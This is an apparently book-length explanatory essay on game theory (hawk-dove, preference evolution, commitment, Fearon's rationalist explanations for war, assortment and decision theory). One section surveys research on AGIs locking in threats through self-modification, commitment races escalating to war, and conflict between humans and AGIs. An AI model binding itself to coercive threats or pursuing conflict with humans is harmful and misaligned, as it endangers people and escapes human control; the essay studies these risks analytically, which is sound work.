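### When selection acts on the goals themselves

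Selection might still matter for an optimizing agent if it shaped the agent's goals. Economists study this possibility with the indirect evolutionary approach, which *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) traces to Güth and Yaari (1992). In these models, each individual chooses rationally according to its own preferences, but the number of offspring it has depends on a separate set of payoffs. Preferences that lead to more offspring become more common, even if individuals don't care about having offspring.

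Suppose the payoffs in the standard example's table are measured in offspring, and most players, called ordinary players, want to maximize them. A second type, called enthusiasts, enjoy fighting and value each fight at 3.5 more than its payoff in the table. An enthusiast therefore values a fight with a Hawk at 0.5, which is more than the 0 it would get by yielding, so it always fights.

If players can see each other's preferences, an ordinary player yields to an enthusiast, so the enthusiast gets 4 and the ordinary player gets 0. Two enthusiasts fight and get −3 each. Suppose two ordinary players play the mixed equilibrium and get 1.2 each. If a share z of the population are enthusiasts, they average −3z + 4(1 − z), while ordinary players average 1.2(1 − z). These are equal when z is about 0.48. A taste for fighting therefore spreads to almost half the population, although it makes people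 fight when yielding would bring them more offspring. At that share, about 28% of contests end in a fight, compared with 16% under the ordinary mix, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.62.

If players can't see each other's preferences, they can't single out enthusiasts to yield to, so enthusiasm brings no advantage. When fewer than 40% of players are enthusiasts, ordinary players can fight often enough to bring the total frequency of fighting to 40%, and everyone averages 1.2. When more than 40% are enthusiasts, all the ordinary players yield and do better than the enthusiasts, whose share falls until the frequency of fighting is back to 40%.

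Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, prove more general results of this kind. If players can't see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are offspring. If they can see them, any stable outcome must be efficient, which in the standard example means that everyone shares. The mixture of 48% enthusiasts and 52% ordinary players therefore can't be stable once all other preferences can appear. For example, newcomers indifferent to the outcome could treat everyone else as the residents do, but share with each other for a payoff of 2.

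Preferences that include a willingness to fight can still support sharing. Suppose everyone most wants to match their opponent, sharing with those who share and fighting those who fight. Two of these "matchers" can share and get 2 each. An enthusiast that enters this population gets into a fight every time and averages −3. An ordinary player wants to do the opposite of its opponent. In its only equilibrium with a matcher, the matcher fights with probability 0.4 and the ordinary player averages 1.2. Both newcomers get less than the matchers get by sharing with each other.

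Opponents' preferences are usually partly visible. Dekel and colleagues find that, for outcomes in pure strategies, their conclusions about fully visible and fully hidden preferences mostly still hold when players almost always or almost never see each other's preferences. The exception is inefficient strict equilibria, such as everyone using the worse of two incompatible standards. Such an equilibrium is stable if preferences are completely hidden, but it may not be if players have any chance of seeing an opponent's preferences, because a few newcomers could use the better standard whenever they recognized each other. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo 2017) shows that the kind of information matters as well as how often players get it. If the signals are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable even if players always receive them.

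Distorted preferences can also be an advantage in games other than hawk-dove. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, consider players who act on a distorted version of their true payoffs. They find that in nearly all games, and for nearly every way of distorting the payoffs, some distortion helps the player by changing what others do. Selection for higher payoffs won't eliminate such distortions, so the population doesn't end up maximizing its true payoffs. They also show that the population may not maximize its true payoffs when players observe each other's preferences imperfectly.

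Hawk-dove rewards distortion especially strongly. In Norman's model, two players see each other's biases towards one action with slight errors, and he describes hawk-dove as an "arms race" in those biases. With the standard payoffs, if neither player is biased enough to fight whatever the other does, his model predicts that the one with the larger bias towards fighting, even if only slightly larger, will fight and win the whole prize while the other yields. The race harms both players once their biases rise above 3, because each will then fight even when expecting the other to fight.

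Distorted preferences can evolve for other reasons too. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated 500 agents that each had three neighbours and chose whether to give up some payoff so that a neighbour gained more. In a single encounter, an agent always got a higher payoff by not giving. Each agent inherited its own perception of the payoffs and acted rationally on it, while the true payoffs determined its chances of reproducing. When the neighbour's gain was about 4.3 times the giver's loss, most agents evolved perceptions that made cooperation the only rational choice, and none perceived the game correctly. When the gain was about 2.1 times the loss, most agents evolved a roughly correct perception. Assortment helped cooperators in these simulations, because offspring settled next to their parents.

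All of these models predict which preferences will be common. *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, for example, models how the distribution of preferences in a population changes over time. If such a process produced an agent whose goal is unknown, the distribution is useful evidence about that goal. An observer who already knows the goal should predict the agent's behaviour from it and from what the agent expects its opponent to do. Using the distribution as evidence about a designed agent would also require showing that a comparable process shaped its goal. Whether AI developers' choices among systems amount to such a process is a separate question.

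Once an individual has its preferences, it has no reason to consider the payoffs that selected them. Norman describes his players as "quite insouciant of underlying fitnesses". Suppose enthusiasts made up 60% of the population in the version with visible preferences. They would average −0.2 in offspring, compared with 0.48 for ordinary players, and their share would fall over the following generations. But each living enthusiast would keep fighting in every contest, because it would still rather fight than yield.

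## Adding foresight and the power to commit

When players could see one another's preferences, those who enjoyed fighting took the whole prize from those who didn't. An agent that doesn't enjoy fighting can get the same result if it can commit to fight and let its opponent see the commitment. This isn't possible in the usual hawk-dove game, because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

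This takes both foresight and commitment. Foresight means taking into account how others will respond to one's actions. Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action before the other player chooses, in a way that player can see and believe. In a single contest, either ability is of little use without the other.

In one example, an opponent currently fights 60% of the time but will switch to its best reply once it sees what the agent has committed to. An agent that can commit but has no foresight calculates from the 60% that yielding earns 0.8 and fighting earns −0.2, so it commits to yielding. The opponent then fights every time, and the agent gets 0. With foresight, the agent would have committed to fighting and earned 4. An agent with foresight but no way to commit may know that the opponent would yield if it were sure the agent would fight. But the opponent responds to what it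 expects, and the agent's private decision to fight doesn't change that expectation, so the agent's best option is to yield and earn 0.8.

Over repeated contests, foresight can be useful by itself, because the opponent sees what the agent did last time. If three fights in a row would persuade an opponent to yield from then on, the agent would lose 9 on average over those fights and recover the loss within three more contests.

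### One opponent or a million

Suppose the agent commits to fighting with probability x. The opponent sees x, but not the outcome of any randomizing, and chooses its best reply.

- If x is above 0.4, the opponent yields, and the agent earns 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x.
- If x is below 0.4, the opponent fights, and the agent earns −3x, which is at most 0.

The agent therefore does best to set x at 1 and earn 4. The evolutionarily stable value, 0.4, is a poor choice because it leaves the opponent indifferent between yielding and fighting. The agent gets 2.8 if the opponent yields and −1.2 if it fights. Raising x to 0.41 secures 2.82, because the opponent then does better by yielding. Nobody is injured when the agent commits to Hawk, so the two sides together earn 4, compared with 2.4 when both play the stable mix, but the opponent's share falls from 1.2 to 0.

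A member of a large, anonymous population can't do this. Its opponents respond to the overall share of Hawks, and in a population of a million, one member switching from Dove to Hawk changes that share by one part in a million. It earns 1.2 at the stable mix whatever it commits to. Fighting at a loss to deter opponents from fighting later doesn't help either, because the benefit goes to whoever meets those opponents next.

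Anonymity matters here as well as size. If each opponent could see that this particular member had committed to fight, they would all yield, however many there were. Pesendorfer and Levine examine a related paradox in *When are Agents Negligible?* When players interact over time, a very large finite population can have radically different equilibria from an idealized infinite one. If everyone observes everyone else perfectly, a whole population can respond to one member's actions. The paradox disappears if players observe one another's actions with some noise, provided that the total noise doesn't shrink too fast as the population grows.

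An agent can also be the one large player among many small ones, like a company that has disputes with thousands of customers. *When are nonanonymous players negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that noise makes the small players negligible here too, even if they aren't anonymous, as long as the large player's number of possible actions stays bounded. The company still has a reason to consider how its policy will change its customers' behaviour, but a single customer can mostly ignore its own effect on the company's behaviour.

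### Making a commitment believable

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up the freedom to retreat. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he doesn't believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would now lose money by buying at any higher price, and the seller can see that.

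The same method works in hawk-dove. Suppose the agent has to forfeit 3.5 if it plays Dove. Yielding to a Hawk then earns it −3.5, compared with −3 from fighting, and sharing with a Dove earns it −1.5, compared with 4 from taking the prize. Fighting is therefore better whatever the opponent does. An opponent that knows this yields, so the agent never forfeits anything. Any forfeit above 3 has this effect.

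Schelling points out that the seller could undermine such a contract by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet therefore works better if the third party is hard to reach. A buyer's representative can also say that the board authorized $16,000 and won't meet again for months, but this works only if the seller can verify it. A union leader can stake his reputation on a wage demand, but both the demand and the final settlement must be public.

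The opponent doesn't have to be certain that the commitment is real. In the standard example, it does better to yield if it thinks the agent is more than 40% likely to fight. A bluff therefore works as well as an unbreakable commitment even if the opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent would yield. If an injury would reduce the opponent's payoff by 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 4%. Very harmful threats can therefore succeed even when the opponent thinks they are probably bluffs, though Schelling adds that a threat can be so extreme that its target dismisses it as "too awful to be real".

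The opponent also has to learn of the commitment before it makes its own choice. Suppose it will fight unless it hears in time. The agent earns 4 if the message arrives in time and −3 if it doesn't, compared with 0 for yielding, so committing is worthwhile only if the message has more than a 3/7 (about 43%) chance of arriving in time. An opponent may therefore gain by making itself hard to reach, but only if the agent knows this before committing.

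Commitment is even more valuable in the war of attrition. With V = 4, an agent that visibly binds itself to wait 5 units gets the prize at once, for the same reason that an intruder gives way to an owner who plans to wait that long. Its expected payoff rises from 0 to 4. If it committed to wait only 3, the opponent could profit by outlasting it, and the agent would lose 3. The agent therefore needs to know how much the prize is worth to the opponent, which may be more than it is worth to the agent.

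If both sides commit to waiting times without seeing each other's, they are playing Maynard Smith's original game. His animals also fix their waiting times in advance, and they gain nothing on average.

### When both sides can commit

Now give both sides in hawk-dove the power to bind themselves to Hawk, and let them decide at the same moment whether to use it. If only one commits, the other sees this and yields. If both commit, neither can back out of the fight. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, and suppose they then reach the mixed equilibrium. The payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

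| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | −3 | 4 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 1.2 |

If the other side commits with probability c, committing earns 4 − 7c and waiting earns 1.2(1 − c). These are equal when c = 2.8/5.8, or about 0.48. In this symmetric equilibrium, both sides commit in about 23% of contests. Neither commits in about 27%, and 16% of those end in a fight. Fights therefore rise from 16% to about 28% of contests, and each side's expected payoff falls from 1.2 to about 0.62. The population with 48% enthusiasts has the same figures, because a visible taste for fighting produces the same payoff table.

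Both sides would be better off if neither could commit. But neither side gains if it alone gives up that power, since an agent that can't commit gets nothing against one that commits.

This table is a new hawk-dove game, so it also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one side commits and the other waits. The committing side gets 4 and the other gets 0, which is better than the −3 it would get by committing too. The payoffs don't determine which side commits. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, find a similar pattern in a model where binding commitments have a small cost. If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive the repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. In two of them one player takes everything, and the third has a high probability of conflict.

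The payoffs depend on what the players do if both wait. If they share, waiting together is worth 2 instead of 1.2, and the table is the original hawk-dove table with new labels.

| If both wait, they | Payoff without commitment | Chance that each commits | Fights without commitment | Fights with commitment | Payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| play the mix | 1.2 | 48% | 16% | 28% | 0.62 |
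| share | 2 | 40% | 0% | 16% | 1.2 |

Peaceful players are less eager to commit, because they have more to gain if both wait. But the power to commit lowers each one's payoff by 0.8 on average, compared with 0.58 for players who would have used the mix.

More reliable commitments can make matters worse. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), gives this warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. Greater credibility could encourage such systems to commit to threats more often, and increase the total harm from conflict. To see how this might happen, suppose that attempts to commit sometimes fail, and that a side whose attempt fails can still yield to a committed opponent. If both attempts fail, or nobody tries, the two sides play the mix. The symmetric equilibrium then depends on how often attempts succeed:

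| Attempts that succeed | Contests that end in a fight | Payoff to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 14% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 14% | 1.29 |
| 30% | 17% | 1.16 |
| 40% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 48% or more | 28% | 0.62 |

When attempts to commit rarely succeed, a side that commits usually faces an opponent that hasn't, and this settles some contests that might otherwise have led to a fight. As attempts become more reliable, both sides more often succeed in the same contest. Once the chance of success exceeds 48%, the sides attempt to commit less often, which keeps the number of fights steady.

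### Commitment races

In practice, the two sides may commit at different times, and news of a commitment takes time to arrive. Suppose each side would commit to Hawk at a random moment within the same hour, and each learns of the other's commitment six minutes after it happens. There is a 19% chance that both commit before hearing from the other, and each side's expected payoff is 1.05. If one side instead commits at the start of the hour while the other still picks a random moment, the chance of a clash falls to 10% and the early side's expected payoff rises to 3.3. The other side has the same incentive to move earlier. If both keep doing so, they eventually commit within six minutes of each other, before either can learn of the other's commitment.

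In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems might get caught in a race like this. He is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about. He calls them "bullies", because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. Two such agents each have a reason to make commitments before learning of the other's.

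An agent comes first in this race if it commits before learning about the other's commitments, even if it acts later by the clock. An agent that binds itself before thinking about its opponent can't be deterred by what that opponent has done. Schelling described a similar advantage for a bargainer who is known to be unreachable. Kokotajlo argues that an agent can gain this advantage by thinking less, so it may bind itself before it understands what it is doing.

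Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different definitions of bullying. One objects to demands that exceed the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 12 units of a resource, and Bob can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 6 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 8 and Bob 4. If Ann insists on 8 and Bob insists on 6, their demands add up to 14, and each regards the other as the bully. Kokotajlo's AGIs discover their disagreement many years later and end up in all-out war.

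He considers the objection that costly threats are rare in human society. He replies that people usually can't bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AGI might be able to do so by altering its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome.

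### Can an agent refuse to be bullied?

Clifton mentions a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for bargaining between agents with different ideas of fairness. Under this proposal, an agent rejects an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable. If the fair division of 10 is 5 each and somebody demands 6, the other side accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less than 5 on average.

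In hawk-dove, an agent could adopt the policy of sharing with opponents that don't commit, and fighting committed Hawks 30% of the time and yielding to them otherwise. An opponent that commits to Hawk against this agent gets 4 − 7 × 0.3 = 1.9 on average, less than the 2 it would get from sharing. An opponent that knows the policy and cares only about its payoff therefore won't commit. But if the opponent has already committed, the agent loses 0.9 on average by following the policy, when it could get 0 by always yielding.

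The policy's value therefore depends on how many opponents it deters. Suppose every opponent would commit against an agent that always gives in, and a share u would commit whatever the agent's policy. The agent earns 2(1 − u) − 0.9u by resisting and 0 by giving in, so resisting is better when u is below about 69%. This threshold is high, but it assumes that all the other opponents learn of the policy before deciding whether to commit.

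This assumption is the main point of disagreement in a discussion attached to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems. One participant expects smart agents to solve the problem with a policy of this kind, because it would be irrational to threaten an agent known to follow it. Another, who wrote the agenda, replies that the opponent may have committed while expecting the agent to follow some other policy, so the threat was a reasonable gamble that turned out badly. In the agenda's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

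*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until it had made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. This aim is more plausible, since not simulating the other side protects an agent from pressure but doesn't make its demands compatible with the other side's.

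The Center itself proposes reducing the harm from a clash without trying to settle who should get what. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two sides might agree to replace dangerous fights with less harmful contests while making the same demands as before.

The last condition is essential. Suppose the agreement halves the injury cost in the standard example from 10 to 5. If both sides keep fighting 40% of the time, each side's average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.6. But if they adjust to the lower cost, the stable probability of fighting rises to 80%. Fights then occur in 64% of contests, and the average payoff falls to 0.4. Agents might adjust in this way, so the agenda includes an open research problem about when they would agree to such a change without raising their demands.

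Clifton also suggests commitments that lead to another round of bargaining if they clash. Each side would have to make its commitment conditional on the other's.

### Why capable agents might settle instead

Both sides suffer losses in a fight, so both would gain by agreeing in advance to an outcome that avoids those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fail to do this. In his example, two sides can divide $100 or fight for it. Fighting costs each side $20, and each has an even chance of winning the full $100, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average. Both prefer any division that gives each side more than $30.

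More generally, let side A win a fight with probability p, and let the harm from fighting be a for A and b for B, as fractions of the prize's value. A prefers any share above p − a to a fight, and B prefers any division that gives A less than p + b. The range between these limits is a + b wide, so more harmful fights leave more room for agreement.

In the standard hawk-dove example, p is one half, and each side's expected injury cost is 5, or 1.25 times the prize. The range runs from −0.75 to 1.75 times the prize, so it includes every possible division. Even getting nothing is better than a certain fight. If failure to agree leads to the mixed equilibrium instead, both sides gain from any division that gives each a payoff above 1.2.

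Fearon's result requires that the sides recognize there is one true probability of winning, that neither enjoys taking risks, and that the prize is divisible. He argues that these conditions usually hold, at least in principle, so anyone explaining war has to identify what prevents an agreement. He finds two convincing explanations.

One reason rational sides may still fight is private information that a side has a reason to misrepresent. If both sides in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no division satisfies both. In hawk-dove, both sides prefer a fight to an equal split only if each puts its chance of winning above 6/7, or about 86%. Rational sides can disagree this much only if they have different information, and they could in principle avoid the fight by sharing it.

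But an opponent may do better by lying. Suppose 10% of opponents are tough, with an injury cost of only 3, so a fight is worth 0.5 to them. The others have the usual cost of 10. The agent makes one demand, and refusal means a fight. If it offers every opponent 1, it keeps 3. If it demands everything, it gets 4 from ordinary opponents but has to fight the tough ones, for an average of 3.3. It therefore demands everything, and 10% of contests end in fights that leave both sides worse off than if the agent had offered 1. A tough opponent can't prevent this just by announcing that it is tough, because an ordinary opponent would say the same thing to get the offer of 1.

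Fearon's other answer is that a side may be unable to commit to an agreement. Suppose a prize yields 4 a year for ten years, and a fight now would decide who gets all 40. If each side is equally likely to win and injury takes 10 from the loser's payoff, each values the fight at 15. Both would prefer to split the prize for 20 each. But if one side will soon be strong enough to take everything, the weaker side can count on at most 4, this year's income. It does better to fight now, unless the stronger side can make a binding promise to share the income from the other nine years.

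*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states competing over advanced AI, and concludes that the commitment problem is more important. A state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power has a reason to attack first, and may not believe the rival's promises to use that power with restraint.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AGIs with conflicting goals. He thinks agreement would be especially difficult because AI capabilities are hard to measure and could increase suddenly. The two sides might also lack shared reference points for limiting a war. Human armies can agree to spare cities or civilians, but an AI system may have neither. His proposals include better measurement of capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. His analysis assumes that the two sides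 have roughly comparable power, and it doesn't apply to systems so strong that they would lose almost nothing by fighting humans.

AGIs might be better than people at solving the problems Fearon describes. Clifton suggests they could let others inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. But early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can do these things. Some may also be too complex for anyone to verify what they would do.

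Better ways to commit don't prevent incompatible demands, which Clifton treats as a separate cause of conflict. Fearon's commitment problem arises when agents can't bind themselves to a settlement, whereas a commitment race arises when they can bind themselves to a demand. Agents that can do both may still race. Even if two agents are certain to reach an enforceable agreement to share once both have waited, each commits to Hawk 40% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They avoid the race only if they make the agreement before either can commit to a demand.

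Fearon also considers a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, but finds it less convincing because the sides could pay each other or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In hawk-dove terms, a coin toss settles the contest without commitment only if the loser prefers yielding to fighting. With an injury cost of 10, the loser prefers to yield as long as it expects the winner to fight. With an injury cost of 3, the loser would gain 0.5 by fighting, so it needs to have bound itself to accept the result.

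### What the hawk-dove table leaves out

Several features of hawk-dove rule out a negotiated settlement by assumption:

- The players choose once, at the same time, and can't make offers beforehand.
- They can share the prize only equally. One can't take three quarters of it or pay the other to leave.
- A player can't agree to share on condition that the other does. It has to play Dove and risk losing everything to a Hawk.
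- No outside authority enforces a promise to share, although each player would gain 2 by breaking it.

The 16% of contests that end in a fight under the mix occur because the players fail to coordinate on who will yield. Private information can't explain these fights, because the game also assumes that both players know the value of the prize and the cost of injury, and that they are equally likely to win a fight.

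One enforceable offer before the contest is enough to eliminate fights. Suppose one side can propose any division of the prize, and the two play the usual mix if the other refuses. The proposer offers slightly more than the 1.2 the other side would expect from the mix, the other side accepts, and the proposer keeps almost 2.8. The predicted frequency of fighting falls from 16% to zero, with the prize and injury cost unchanged.

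## When the opponent is a copy of the agent or resembles it

Two agents can also avoid a fight without offers or promises if each has good reason to expect the other to make the same choice. Choosing Hawk then probably leads to a fight, and choosing Dove to sharing. Selection produces a similar effect when players with the same strategy tend to meet, but it is disputed whether a deliberating agent may rely on the expected match when deciding what to do.

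### Assortment in the standard example

Assortment is a tendency for players with the same strategy to meet more often than they would by chance. The usual biological example is relatives that live close together. In a simple model, each player meets another with the same strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a very large population.

Start with fixed types, and let h be the share of Hawks. A Hawk meets another Hawk with probability r + (1 − r)h, while a Dove meets a Hawk with probability (1 − r)h. Fighting then earns more than yielding by

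(1 − r)(2 − 5h) − 5r.

The first term is the familiar advantage against a random opponent. The second arises because a Hawk that meets its own kind gets −3 and a Dove that meets its own kind gets 2. The two types do equally well at

h = 0.4 − r/(1 − r).

Now suppose everyone randomizes. Residents fight with probability s and a few mutants fight with probability p. A mutant earns 2 − 5p² on average against its own kind and 2 − 2s + p(2 − 5s) against a resident, so its expected payoff is

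r(2 − 5p²) + (1 − r)(2 − 2s + p(2 − 5s)).

For s to be stable, this must be highest at p = s. Setting the slope to zero there gives (1 − r)(2 − 5s) = 10rs, so

s = 0.4(1 − r)/(1 + r).

| r | Stable share of Hawks, fixed types | Stable probability of fighting, randomizers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 13% |

Without assortment, fights are equally common among fixed types and randomizers. At r = 0.2, fights make up 4.8% of contests among fixed types and 7.1% among randomizers. This is because fighting does less harm to a randomizing lineage: two lifelong Hawks always fight when they meet, but two relatives that each choose to fight 27% of the time usually don't both choose it in the same contest.

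With assortment, selection is also no longer neutral between the two populations, because it favors lineages that randomize over lineages of lifelong Hawks or Doves. In the population with 15% lifelong Hawks, everyone averages 1.76, but a new lineage that fights half the time would average 2.01. In the population of randomizers, who fight with probability s, a mutant that fights with a different probability p does worse than the residents by 5r(p − s)², even while it is rare.

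If contestants in the war of attrition draw a new waiting time for each contest, the same calculation lowers their average planned wait from V to V(1 − r)/(1 + r). With V = 4 and r = 0.2, the average planned wait falls from 4 units to about 2.67. Contests then last about 1.33 units on average, and each side gains an average of about 0.67 instead of nothing.

### Contests between relatives

Maynard Smith raised the problem of relatives playing hawk-dove in 1978, and by the following year biologists had found, to some surprise, that fixed types and randomizers need separate treatment. A popular shortcut suggested by the biologist William Hamilton, who developed the theory of kin selection, hides this difference. The shortcut is to add to each player's payoff a fraction of its partner's payoff equal to their relatedness, r, and then analyse the new table as usual. At r = 0.2, Hawk's payoffs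 become −3.6 against Hawk and 4 against Dove, and Dove's become 0.8 and 2.4. The new table's equilibrium is 27% Hawk, which is correct for randomizers but far too high for fixed types.

Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, gives an example in which the shortcut is badly misleading. Two defectors get 2 each, two cooperators get 3 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. If the players are clones, the shortcut adds the partner's whole payoff to each player's own. With these adjusted payoffs, the stable state appears to be a mixture in which two thirds cooperate. But a clone always meets its own type, so cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2, and cooperation should take over.

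His clones are fixed types. If they instead shared a probability of cooperating and each drew its action independently, their average payoff would peak at 3.33 when that probability was two thirds. The shortcut again gives the answer for clones that randomize.

The two readings agree when helping always has the same cost to the helper and the same benefit to the partner. Skyrms shows that cooperation then spreads if R × benefit exceeds the cost (Hamilton's rule), where R is a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one. Hawk-dove doesn't fit this rule because yielding lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a Dove but raises it by 3 against a Hawk. *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985) finds that the rule fails when effects are non-additive in this way, though extra coefficients can fix it.

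Even a correct payoff calculation may not match the genetics. Hines and Maynard Smith found in 1979 that the two correspond simply for games with a payoff table. *Unifying genetic and game theoretic models of kin selection for continuous traits* (1998) finds no simple correspondence for traits that vary continuously. When fitness depends on what others do, models that ignore the genetics can fail even under weak selection. Applying the war of attrition to relatives therefore requires more care than applying hawk-dove.

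### Fitness and conditional expected utility

In standard decision theory, as Leonard Savage formulated it, an agent weights each possible outcome of an action by a probability that doesn't depend on which action it takes. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* uses conditional probabilities instead, meaning how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes that action. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, pointed out that expected fitness under assortment has Jeffrey's form:

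fitness of A = sum over B of (chance that an A-player meets B) × (payoff of A against B).

With random pairing, the chance of meeting B is the same for everyone and the formula reduces to Savage's.

His example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two cooperators get 0.9 each, and two defectors get 0.6 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose half the population cooperates and each player has a 90% chance of meeting someone who makes the same choice.

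| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 |
| Savage's rule | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 |

Cooperators average 0.81 and defectors 0.64, so cooperation spreads even though defection strictly dominates it. This does not contradict Akin's proof that the replicator dynamics eliminate strictly dominated strategies, because that proof assumes random pairing. A defector still earns more than a cooperator would against the same partner, but it is more likely than a cooperator to be paired with a defector.

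In this game, a 90% chance of meeting one's own kind when the population is evenly split corresponds to r = 0.8. If r stays above 2/3, cooperation takes over from any mixed starting point, and if r is below 1/4, defection does. Between those values, the outcome depends on the initial number of cooperators. Skyrms proves that under perfect correlation, where each individual meets only its own kind, selection must favour a strategy that does better against itself than any other strategy does against itself.

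Jeffrey was uneasy about recommending cooperation to a deliberating agent in such a case, and in the 1983 edition of his book he added a test called ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if no other action looks better once the agent has made the decision and taken it into account in judging what others will do. An agent that has decided to cooperate in the example thinks its partner is 90% likely to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 0.81, but defecting at the last moment would be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so cooperation is not ratifiable. Defection is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided to defect expects 0.64 from defecting and only 0.09 from switching to cooperation.

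Skyrms argues that a variant of this test is the right way to extend the ESS concept to correlated pairing. A strategy passes his version if it has the highest fitness whenever nearly everyone uses it, with each alternative's fitness calculated from the partners its users would meet. Cooperation passes with r = 0.8. When nearly everyone cooperates, cooperators earn about 0.9, while the rare defectors meet one another 80% of the time and earn about 0.68.

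The two tests give opposite results because an agent that changes its mind late doesn't affect its partner's strategy, while a lineage that starts to defect also meets more defectors. Stability under assortment therefore doesn't show that an individual would keep to the stable strategy if it could reconsider.

### Whether a deliberating agent may reason this way

Biologists often ask what an animal would choose if it were a rational agent trying to maximize its fitness. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification and argued in 1998 that it can give wrong predictions. His first example was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, credit him with the observation that cooperation can evolve in this game if players meet others of their own type, even though defecting is still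 rational.

He also considered two players who know they will play the game above exactly ten times. If both are rational and each knows the other is, both defect in the last round, which leaves no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Selection involves no such reasoning. In a population that contains only permanent defectors and "tit-for-tat" players, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move, tit-for-tat does better once about 19% of players use it. A variant that defects in the last round would earn 9.1 against tit-for-tat, compared with the 9 that tit-for-tat earns against itself, but the variant can spread only after a mutation produces it.

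Samir Okasha, who has written a book on treating evolved organisms as agents, lists cooperation as one of six phenomena in which adaptation and rationality diverge, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The others are fairness, trust, intransitive preferences, risky choice and choice over time.

Defenders of the heuristic reply that the imagined agent should use Jeffrey's rule. The agent then compares 0.81 with 0.64, cooperates, and gives the right prediction wherever cooperation can evolve. Sober had anticipated this reply. He made his conclusion conditional on the dominance principle, that an agent should never choose an action that does worse than another in every case, and he acknowledged that some decision theories reject it.

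The reply succeeds as a defence of a predictive tool. But it succeeds because Jeffrey's rule and the fitness calculation are the same formula, so it can't show that an agent with a goal of its own *should* follow that rule. For that, one has to settle an older dispute between two theories:

- **Evidential decision theory** tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It uses Jeffrey's conditional probabilities.
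- **Causal decision theory** tells it to choose the action with the best expected effects. Evidence that an action provides about things it doesn't influence is irrelevant.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing a thousand. Evidential theorists usually take one box, because those who do so almost always get the million. Causal theorists take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem, because each player's choice serves as a prediction of the other's.

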